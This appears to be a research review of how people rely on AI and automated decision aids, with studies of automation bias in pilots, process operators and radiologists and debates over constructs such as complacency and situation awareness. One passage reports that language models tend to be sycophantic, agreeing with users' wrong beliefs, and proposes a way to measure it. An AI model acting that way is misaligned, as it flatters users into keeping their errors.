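Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person could expect to do better by following it. Moray and Inagaki had made a similar point about complacency.

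### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

Outcome-graded scores can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The doctor scored 79% and would have scored 80% by accepting every AI answer, which suggests she relied on it too little. But in most cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong, she accepted its advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published experiments and proposes a measure that avoids it.

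They define the reliance level as the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, initial answer and AI advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. For the plaster casts, the comparison looks like this.

| Who decides | Reliance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
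| Someone who always follows the AI (the rational baseline) | 100% | 80% |
| The ideal decision-maker (the rational benchmark) | 67% | 84% |
| The ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI as often as the doctor does | 70% | 83.6% |
| The doctor | 70% | 79% |

The baseline is always following the AI or never following it, whichever is more accurate. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only in the 20 disagreements where the image is clear. Her accuracy is 60 + 17 + 7 = 84%, with 60 points from cases where the AI and the doctor agree, 17 from disagreements over clear images and 7 from disagreements over images with a cast. If she has to follow the AI in one more disagreement, the image will have a cast. The AI is right in 30% of those disagreements and the doctor in 70%, so she loses 0.4 points on average.

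The doctor's shortfall of 5 points then splits into two parts:

- The reliance loss, from following the AI at the wrong overall rate, is 84 − 83.6 = 0.4 points.
- The discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 83.6 − 79 = 4.6 points.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 4 points here. Telling the doctor that the AI often misreads images with a cast could improve her accuracy by nearly 5 points, while telling her to trust the AI a little less would gain her almost nothing. The method also works with payoffs instead of accuracy, so a missed fracture can count for more than a needless treatment.

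Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss in performance, most of which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

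In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the people's answers along with the AI's. The experiment was therefore of little use for learning how to combine the two.

These results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. When every case is different, as with written reviews, we can't directly calculate how likely the AI was to be right about a particular one. Guo and colleagues' main analysis gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which exaggerates the discrimination loss because no real person could do as well. They report that their conclusions also held in a more cautious analysis that grouped similar cases. The method also assumes that the person picks either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't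 cover compromises like the air traffic controller's 65%.

### Does answering first change what people do?

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an initial answer before giving advice. Four showed the advice with the task, and some did both. In many workplaces, though, the advice is on the screen from the start. Asking for an initial answer could make people think harder about the case, or make them reluctant to change that answer once they have committed to it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that delaying the advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

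Two direct comparisons suggest that answering before seeing an AI's prediction changes people's behaviour. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it straight away. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, those who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

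The other comparison uses data from *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), in which participants classified images of animals and vehicles. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that people who answered before seeing the AI's answer accepted fewer of its answers and were less accurate. They describe the lower acceptance rate as an improvement because it was closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%. But accepting 59% of the answers is ideal only for someone who can pick out exactly the correct ones. By their own equations for yes-or-no decisions, someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by accepting all of it if the AI is right more than half the time.

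Researchers can do without the initial answer, but they lose information. For yes-or-no decisions, they can still work out how often people followed correct advice:

correct advice followed = (agreement + AI accuracy + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

For the doctor, this is (91 + 80 + 79 − 100)/2 = 75%, so she accepted wrong advice in 91 − 75 = 16% of cases. In 10 of those 16 cases she would have made the same mistake alone, but the formula can't show this. Tejeda and colleagues instead built a statistical model to infer how people rely on an AI without asking them for an initial answer.

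Even people's initial answers may not show what they would have thought without the AI, as the drift towards dengue in von Felten and colleagues' experiment suggests. Someone who has learned from an AI's earlier advice may agree with it before seeing its next answer, and the appropriateness view excludes such cases. Comparison with a separate group who never see the AI would reveal this drift, but not what any one person would have answered without the AI.

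It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. The 22 experiments averaged 309 participants, but 20 of the experiments used lay people, mostly recruited online. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. A doctor who has read thousands of X-rays may have good reason to defend her first answer, unlike a lay person guessing whether a hotel review is fake.

### When the advice is a page of text

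The measures described so far apply to advice that is either right or wrong and that the person either accepts or rejects. A language model may instead write a page in which most statements are correct, one is false and several are matters of opinion. The user may copy some of it, reword some and ask about the rest. Raees and Papangelis describe metrics for this kind of advice as highly underexplored.

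*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance on language models as relying on them beyond their warranted capabilities. This includes accepting incorrect output and handing over decisions that people should make themselves. When people hand over a decision, there may be no initial answer to use for comparison. The paper distinguishes over-reliance, which happens in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the model replace one's own judgement. A test with a few dozen questions can measure over-reliance but would probably miss overdependence.

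A researcher could score the text claim by claim. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a drug, and eight of the ten claims in its reply are true. Her notes include seven of the true claims and both false ones, so she accepted 88% of the correct advice and 100% of the wrong advice. If she wrote down what she knew beforehand, the researcher could also calculate her RAIR and RSR. But the results would depend on how the researcher split the text into claims, and a false claim about the dose matters far more than one about the year of approval.

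Another approach is to measure separately whether people follow the AI's advice, use its explanations, and use the underlying evidence in their decisions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did. This can distinguish someone who accepts a conclusion after reading the evidence from someone who accepts it because the explanation sounds good. People's own ratings of how much they relied on the AI were a poor substitute for observing them, accounting for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

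The distinction matters because fluent text can persuade people even when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without examining them closely. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

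Conversation can also undermine the judge-advisor design, which works best when the advice doesn't depend on the initial judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what users already believe. If the nurse tells the chatbot her wrong answer and it agrees, her initial answer, the advice and her final answer are all wrong. RAIR and RSR leave that case out, so they would not capture this harm. A researcher could measure it by having the model answer each question with and without the user's opinion, and counting how often its answer changes.

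Some questions that people seek advice on, such as whether to leave a job or how to settle a family dispute, have no correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisors that differ in whether their recommendations, and the values behind them, match the person's own. Their choices show what attracts them to an advisor, but not whether they relied on it too much, because a person may be wrong to prefer an advisor that shares her values.

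Outside the laboratory, researchers can count reported failures. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three models classified it as a case of people relying on a system without adequate checking. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as people used AI more, and they made up a sustained share of all reports.

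The counts cover every kind of AI, not only language models, and they depend on what people notice and report. They also can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, because nobody files a report when a user accepts good advice or catches a mistake. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. We can't tell how typical those lawyers were without knowing how many others received invented citations and checked them.

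## When people follow wrong advice, is attention or judgement at fault?

A doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong answer about a fracture gets the same reliance score whether she never looked at the fracture or studied it and decided the AI knew better. Making the fracture easier to notice might help a doctor who didn't look, but it would do little for one who saw it and deferred to the AI.

Researchers use the term "automation bias" whether attention or judgement is at fault. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, apply it to errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking carefully. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation. Because the definition covers both searching and thinking, the label doesn't show which one failed.

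### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose an aid tells a spacecraft operator that a valve has a certain fault, and the nitrogen flow reading shows that the diagnosis is wrong. She might follow the aid for any of three reasons:

- She didn't look at the reading.
- She looked at it without taking it in. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, as with the viewers who missed the gorilla.
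- She took it in but gave it too little weight compared with the aid's diagnosis, which researchers call discounting.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the measurements.

| Measure | Not looking | Looking without taking it in | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Eyes never reach the contradicting evidence | Eyes reach it but stay no longer than usual | Eyes reach it and probably stay longer, because it conflicts with the advice |
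| Information opened | Some of the relevant items | All of them | All of them |
| Processing time | Short overall | The same per item as when the aid is right | Longer per item |
| Memory straight afterwards | She can't report the evidence | She can't report it, or reports what the advice led her to expect | She reports it correctly |

Only discounting is clearly a failure of judgement about the evidence. Not looking can also result from a judgement, since an operator who believes the aid is nearly always right has less reason to check it. Some people would have made the same mistake without the aid, so a study also needs an unaided group.

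### Pilots and false engine warnings

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which crews in a flight simulator dealt with an engine problem using either a paper or an electronic checklist. The electronic checklist pointed to the wrong engine, and 75% of the crews who used it shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those who used paper.

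Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its report of the aircraft's state instead of checking the instruments. That would be a failure to look. But they concluded the same about crews who carried out the steps from memory, so the cause may be that the procedure has become routine, whether or not a computer runs it.

In the 1998 study, pilots flew a simulator with a "glass" cockpit, which has computer screens in place of most dials. Some automation failures came without an alert, and up to 55% of the pilots missed them, depending on the failure. The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that they had been reminded of five other signs of a real fire. None of these signs supported the warning, but every pilot shut down the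 engine.

The pilots may have thought the warning was probably false but carried out the shutdown as a precaution, so the shutdown doesn't prove that they misjudged the evidence.

The pilots' memories make this less likely. Afterwards, 67% of them recalled at least one sign of fire that had not been there. A pilot who had noticed that the other signs were missing, and shut the engine down as a precaution, should have remembered that they were missing. False memories fit better with pilots who didn't check, or who checked without taking in what they saw, and later filled in the usual signs of a fire from expectation. However, people also tend to remember events in ways that justify what they did, so some pilots may have seen the evidence correctly and misremembered it later.

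Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt more accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. We would expect this if many errors came from not checking, although conscientious pilots may also weigh evidence differently from others.

### Students with and without an aid

The 1998 study had no group flying without the automation, so it couldn't show how many failures pilots would have missed anyway. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included such a group in a laboratory experiment published in 1999. Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press.

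The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

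Students without the aid missed only 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%, so the aid caused nearly all of the second group's misses. Judging by the totals, the unaided students also handled almost all of the other six events correctly. The aided group still did better overall.

Discounting probably doesn't explain most of these errors. All the students with the aid correctly recalled that the gauges and map were accurate, and on average they thought the aid gave the right instruction only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A student who noticed that the aid conflicted with the gauges or map would have had no good reason to side with the aid, yet the students followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

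Without eye tracking, the experiment can't show whether people failed to look at the gauges and map or looked without taking in the information. The gauges and map were always on the screen, so checking took only a glance. In a follow-up with 144 students, telling people that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. The students may have ignored the request, or they may have glanced at the gauges as asked without registering the readings.

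Skitka then tested discounting more directly with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined they were flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. Their average score was 0.01, on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The averages were also close to zero in scenarios about a car (−0.01) and a nuclear reactor (0.04). People were more likely to follow a source when it was described as more reliable.

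Skitka concluded that people don't prefer automated information when both sources are equally prominent, so commission errors probably happen because people fail to check the other source. The scenarios show that people can weigh the two sensibly, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour in a cockpit, because the students had nothing else to do and could read each source's reliability on the page. The students also differed from one another, which can't be seen in the averages. In the aircraft scenario, one group leaned towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

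In the car and reactor scenarios, people seem to have preferred acting to doing nothing when there might be a danger, whichever source indicated it. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges showed nothing wrong, people followed the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges indicated a problem and the computer didn't, they followed the gauges in 69%. A false alarm prompts people to act, so a general preference for acting may also explain some commission errors that look like excessive faith in automation.

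### Opening a reading and missing what it shows

In the AutoCAMS simulation, operators have to click on each reading to see it, so researchers can more easily find out who checked. In a first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. All of them had passed a test on diagnosing faults, and the experimenters had warned the aided groups to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

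Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. At the unaided error rate, about three of the 42 would have been wrong, so the aid probably caused about 15 of the 18 errors.

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to look can't explain most of these errors. On average, the 18 opened about as many of the necessary readings as the people who caught the error.

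While the aid was right, the two groups did not differ in how long they spent on each reading. When it was wrong, the people who caught the error slowed down sharply, whereas those who missed it spent no longer per reading than before. Resolving a conflict takes time, so if these people had noticed the conflict and sided with the aid, they should have slowed down too. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that they had looked at the readings without taking them in.

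The timing doesn't prove this, because a person might notice the conflict and dismiss it in a moment, and a few such people wouldn't change the group's average much. Noticing the error also probably caused the extra time, rather than the reverse, so telling people to take longer might not help them. And someone could open a reading out of habit while looking at something else, which would be another case of not looking.

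### Stopping the simulation to ask

In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 engineering students each worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or rejected the diagnosis. They then answered questions about which readings they had checked and how the readings were related.

This time only 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis.

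| What the log and the answers showed | People |
|---|---|
| Hadn't opened every reading they needed | 6 |
| Had opened all of them but couldn't report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened all of them, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Of the four people who couldn't correctly report the readings, three said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much lower than normal, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. The one person who had understood the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid.

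By comparison, only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis couldn't recall all the readings they had checked. A difference this large (4 out of 5 compared with 4 out of 77) is very unlikely to be due to chance. But memory may explain part of it, because people who notice that something is wrong have a reason to remember it.

The three false reports of a normal flow are harder to classify than the table suggests. These people may have guessed the number from the diagnosis without processing it, or they may have read it carelessly because they expected it to be normal. Manzey and colleagues consider it unlikely that expectations distorted how participants interpreted the evidence, because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But people can misread even a clear number if they read it carelessly, and a strong belief about the valve may have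 caused that failure of attention.

Half of the participants saw the aid make one mistake at the start of their session. Only 2 of these 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail. In the groups that worked for longest, people who had seen a failure opened 97% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92%. That difference seems too small to fully explain why they made so many fewer errors, so seeing the aid fail may also have made people more careful when reading what they opened.

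A single failure seems to have prevented most of the commission errors here, at least for about two hours, the length of the longest sessions. This also suggests that the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is too pessimistic in claiming that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### Evidence that people don't need to look for

Sometimes a person can receive contradicting evidence without looking anywhere. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder examined how pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. Some pilots had an aid that identified the type of icing, and others had one that also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

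A failure to look doesn't explain these errors well, because pilots feel an aircraft's movements wherever their eyes are. They may not have noticed what they felt, or they may have noticed it but trusted the aid more. Performance suffered most with the aid that recommended an action. A pilot given a recommendation may not work out what kind of icing the aircraft has, and would then have no diagnosis of her own to compare with the aid's.

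Researchers can also use mathematical models to infer how much weight people give to advice. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) applied one to a task in which people decided whether aircraft were in conflict. In models of this type, evidence for each answer builds up until there is enough for one of them, and people's response times help researchers estimate how fast it built up. The aid might influence how people process the evidence on the display, or its advice might push them towards an answer directly.

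People made more errors with wrong advice than with no aid. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than without an aid, much like the AutoCAMS participants who caught the wrong diagnosis. They mostly treated the aid as an advisor when it was right 75% of the time, but when it was right 95% of the time, its advice drove their answers, especially among those who trusted it more.

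This result seems to support a judgement explanation, because people gave more weight to advice from a more reliable source. But the model uses only people's answers and response times. Someone who ignored the display and pressed whichever button the aid suggested would also appear to be driven by the advice, so the result could also come from people not looking at the display.

### Radiologists and wrong AI advice

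Some of the first clinical evidence came from mammography. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared two groups reading the same mammograms, one with software that marked suspicious areas and one without it. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, readers caught about 21% with the software and 46% without it. Readers using the software may not have looked closely at unmarked areas, or they may have taken the lack of a mark as evidence that an area was healthy.

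More recent studies also find large effects. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that incorrect suggestions impaired radiologists at every level of expertise. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so these differences don't show how much of the error the suggestions caused.

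The 2026 study by Taib and colleagues did include reading without AI. On cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Inexperience can't explain the decline, because the ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience. But they missed 29% of these cancers even without AI, so they might have missed nearly half of the 61% anyway.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' eyes also rested on these cases for shorter periods, which fits with less thorough searching. Gaze on the tumour itself would be better evidence, and radiology researchers have long used it to classify missed tumours. They call a miss a search error if the reader's eyes never reached the tumour, a recognition error if they passed over it briefly, and a decision error if they stayed on it. These error types match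 the three explanations fairly well.

There is better evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. Gommers and colleagues found that with AI support, radiologists spent more of their fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The Radiological Society of North America reported no evidence that total reading time changed. The AI therefore seems to have redirected the radiologists' attention. This improved their accuracy overall, but it could make them more likely to miss a cancer in an area that the AI hasn't marked. The averages across all 150 women don't show whether that happened.

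Judgement probably matters more when the radiologist has already found the lesion and must decide how suspicious it is. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category. Radiologists read mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. When junior radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, the rate of biased decisions was 41.7% without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. With heatmaps, about one in six altered ratings still led senior radiologists to a biased decision.

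The heatmaps might have helped junior radiologists' attention, by making them look at part of the image again, or their judgement, by showing them that the AI had based its rating on something irrelevant. AuntMinnieEurope lists similar possibilities for the errors that remained: radiologists may have misread the heatmaps, given the AI's confidence too much weight when the image was ambiguous, or taken shortcuts under time pressure.

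### How many errors does each explanation account for?

The AutoCAMS experiments are the best basis for an estimate, because they recorded what people opened. Across both experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of them (45%) hadn't opened everything they needed, and 16 (55%) had.

Only the five people in the second experiment who had opened everything were asked what the readings showed, and four of them couldn't report it correctly. If the 11 people in the first experiment who had opened everything divided in the same proportions, about 45% of all the errors came from not looking, 44% from looking at the readings without taking them in, and 11% from discounting them.

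These shares are very uncertain. With 29 people, the true share for not looking could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 64%. The share for discounting depends on a single person out of five. The estimate also counts a few people who would have misdiagnosed the fault without any aid.

Attention therefore appears to explain most of the errors in AutoCAMS, but discounting the readings was unusually hard to justify there, because participants had learned what every reading meant and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. A faint shadow on a mammogram is much more ambiguous. A radiologist can look at it carefully, remember it accurately and still reasonably wonder whether the AI was right not to flag it. Discounting probably accounts for more than a tenth of errors in such cases, but the clinical studies don't show how much more.

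To tell whether attention or judgement is at fault, researchers could track radiologists' gaze on each tumour, ask them straight after some cases what they had seen at that spot, and have them read the same images with and without AI, in random order. Taib and colleagues' study tracked gaze and included unaided readings, but the unaided round always came first. The AutoCAMS experiments included an unaided group and questions about what people had seen, but not in the same experiment, and they did not track gaze.

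Even a study with all of these would leave one ambiguity. Suppose a radiologist never looks at a tumour because the AI cleared that side of the image and she has learned that the AI is usually right. Her gaze would show a failure of attention, but her judgement of the AI would have caused it.

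## Do these constructs explain behaviour or only rename it?

The radiologist missed the tumour because she never looked at the side of the image that the AI had cleared, and a colleague might call her complacent. The word could be informative if it means that she had been checking cleared areas too rarely for some time. In that case, she probably missed tumours in other cleared areas too, and an eye tracker could show whether she had skipped them. But if the missed tumour is the only evidence of complacency, the word just renames the mistake. Critics of cognitive engineering argue that several of its main constructs only rename behaviour in this way.

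### The folk-model charge

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, borrowed the term "folk model" from the philosopher Stephen Stich. It refers to common-sense explanations of behaviour that look scientific but explain little. They used automation complacency as their main example and made three criticisms of such models:

- They replace one label with another, instead of breaking a large construct into parts that researchers can measure.
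- They are immune to falsification. If an operator misses a failure, she was complacent, and if she catches it, she wasn't, so the explanation fits whatever happens.
- People apply them too readily to situations they were never meant for.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

Later papers often cite *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) for the same criticism, but the paper is mainly about how to divide work between people and machines. Dekker and Woods argued against basing that division on lists of what each does better, because automation changes how people work.

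Critics cite the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, in which the crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) writes that the accident report explained the mistake by a circular combination of complacency and lost situation awareness. He cites John Flach's earlier warning about such explanations, in which complacency explains the loss of situation awareness and that loss is also the evidence of complacency.

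The National Transportation Safety Board's formal finding was more specific. It concluded that the crew had failed to use the available cues to work out where they were, and had not checked that they were on the right runway. It added that irrelevant conversation during the taxi had led to a loss of positional awareness. The conversation might have caused the mistake, and researchers could test whether crews who chat make more errors. But "loss of positional awareness" adds almost nothing to the fact that the crew didn't know which runway they were on.

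### The defence

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of empirical research supports situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, a pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still crash because both engines have failed.

They also argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a construct such as workload is false, because it isn't a statement of fact. An experiment could, however, show that a claim about workload is wrong, such as "people respond more slowly to a second task when workload is high."

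The AutoCAMS experiments support this part of the reply. The researchers measured how much people checked before the aid failed, which gave them a measure of complacency separate from missing the failure. People who checked more were more likely to catch a wrong diagnosis, but not clearly more likely to notice a missed alarm. The lack of clear support for the missed-alarm prediction shows that the construct doesn't fit every result.

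This answers the charge that nobody can prove such claims wrong, at least when researchers fix the measure in advance. It doesn't help an investigator who has no record of how the crew normally behaved and infers complacency from the accident.

### What counts as the truth?

Researchers score situation awareness by comparing what a person believes with the true state of the situation, which Parasuraman and colleagues call the "ground truth". Dekker objects that this treats the mind as a mirror of the world, so that anything missing from the mirror looks like the person's fault. After an accident, investigators know which facts mattered and can always point to one that the crew didn't know. In his view, "loss of situation awareness" is merely the difference between what the crew knew and what the investigators know in hindsight.

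The objection is weaker in experiments, because researchers usually choose the questions before they know what will go wrong, so hindsight doesn't affect the score. They still have to decide which facts matter, and a pilot who sensibly ignored a distant aircraft may lose marks for it. After a real accident, hindsight nearly always affects the assessment of what the crew knew. The Lexington crew was unaware of many things about the airport that morning, and their not knowing that they were on the wrong runway stands out because of the crash.

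Dekker also worries about blame. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. Endsley replied in the same journal issue. According to *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), she denied that the construct implies blaming the operator and argued that it helps designers diagnose how to improve a system.

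If a crew didn't know which runway they were on, an investigator can ask what was wrong with the signs and lights or what was wrong with the crew. The construct of situation awareness doesn't determine which question the investigator asks, although a phrase like "lost situation awareness" makes it sound as if the crew was at fault.

### Constructs defined by how people measure them

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (De Winter, 2014) proposes a position between the two sides, based on the statistician David Hand's distinction between representational and operational measurement.

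In representational measurement, the numbers reflect relationships between real things. For example, if you lay two rods end to end, their combined length is the sum of their lengths. In the 1930s, a British committee of physicists and psychologists considered whether anyone could measure sensations this way. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that a law relating sensation to a stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's main target, responded by defining measurement much more broadly, as assigning numbers according to a rule.

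In operational measurement, the procedure defines the attribute. Workload, for instance, would be whatever the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures. The scores don't have to correspond to any single quantity in the brain, but they should help predict something useful, as a quality-of-life questionnaire may help predict the risk of suicide.

De Winter places workload and situation awareness near the operational end of a continuum between the two. On this view, a researcher can still claim that people with higher NASA-TLX scores make more errors in a certain task, if the data show it, but she can't assume that the score explains the errors or that another questionnaire measures the same workload. Strictly, even the three ways of scoring the NASA-TLX described earlier would define three different constructs.

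The position also requires researchers to keep testing and improving their procedures. De Winter found no sign of this with the NASA-TLX. Its use had grown far faster than that of other workload questionnaires, but problems such as inconsistent labels at the ends of its scales had persisted since the 1980s. He thinks the NASA-TLX became dominant mainly because it was already popular.

Dekker calls the operational view an "ethical cop-out" because courts and investigators treat the constructs as real states of mind, whatever researchers intend. This is a good reason to use the terms carefully outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the measures have no predictive value.

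### Do measures of situation awareness agree?

If situation awareness is a single property, different measures of it should agree. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, compared people's ratings of their own awareness with their results on the question-based tests SAGAT and SPAM. Most studies found no significant correlation between the tests and the most popular self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), though some found moderate correlations.

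Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. This is plausible because people can't take into account what they don't know they missed. SART scores also correlated with NASA-TLX workload scores in some studies, perhaps partly because SART includes questions about demands on attention.

Psychologists usually expect measures of the same construct to agree more with each other than with measures of a different construct. SART, a self-rating measure of situation awareness, seems to fail this test. A study that reports better "situation awareness" from SART alone may have found only that people felt more confident.

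### Does situation awareness predict performance?

The evidence that the question-based tests predict performance is better, but critics and defenders report very different figures. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, describe the field's terminology as "hardly predictive-valid". Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, accuse them of cherry-picking and cite Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. In that analysis, situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46.

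Bakdash and colleagues (2021), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, pooled 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of only 0.26. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. If we pick two operators at random, the one with the higher awareness score will perform better about 58% of the time if the correlation is 0.26, and about 65% of the time if it is 0.46.

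Bakdash and colleagues' average covers ten measures, whereas the higher average covers only objective ones. In 2020 they had also criticised Endsley's analysis for selecting results by statistical significance, which exaggerates the average. With 20 participants, for example, a correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be significant, so an average of only the significant results would be high even if the true correlation were small.

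Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's team ignored which aspects of awareness should logically affect which aspects of performance. For example, knowing another aircraft's altitude may have little effect on how smoothly a pilot flies. This criticism is reasonable only if researchers state the expected links before they see the results. Otherwise, they can dismiss a weak correlation as involving the wrong aspect, and the theory becomes as hard to falsify as its critics say.

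Individual studies don't settle the matter, because most are small. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier correlations between SAGAT and performance, including those below. The last column shows the approximate 95% confidence interval for each.

| Task | People | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
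| Surgery | 16 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Air traffic control | 18 | 0.52 | 0.07 to 0.79 |
| Military planning | 20 | 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Emergencies in a flight simulator | 41 | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Avoiding crashes in a driving simulator | 190 | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.55 |

They also list several studies, each with 12 to 42 people, that found no significant correlation. The driving study is the most convincing in the table because it was large and averaged each person's results over at least 84 trials.

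Even a strong correlation between SAGAT scores and performance may not be due to situation awareness. People with good working memory tend to do well both at remembering the state of a display and at most other tasks. In a 2006 study of 89 people, Francis Durso and his colleagues used ordinary cognitive tests to predict air traffic control performance, and found that adding SAGAT did not improve the predictions enough to be worth including. In that task, SAGAT may have largely measured abilities that psychologists could already measure under other names.

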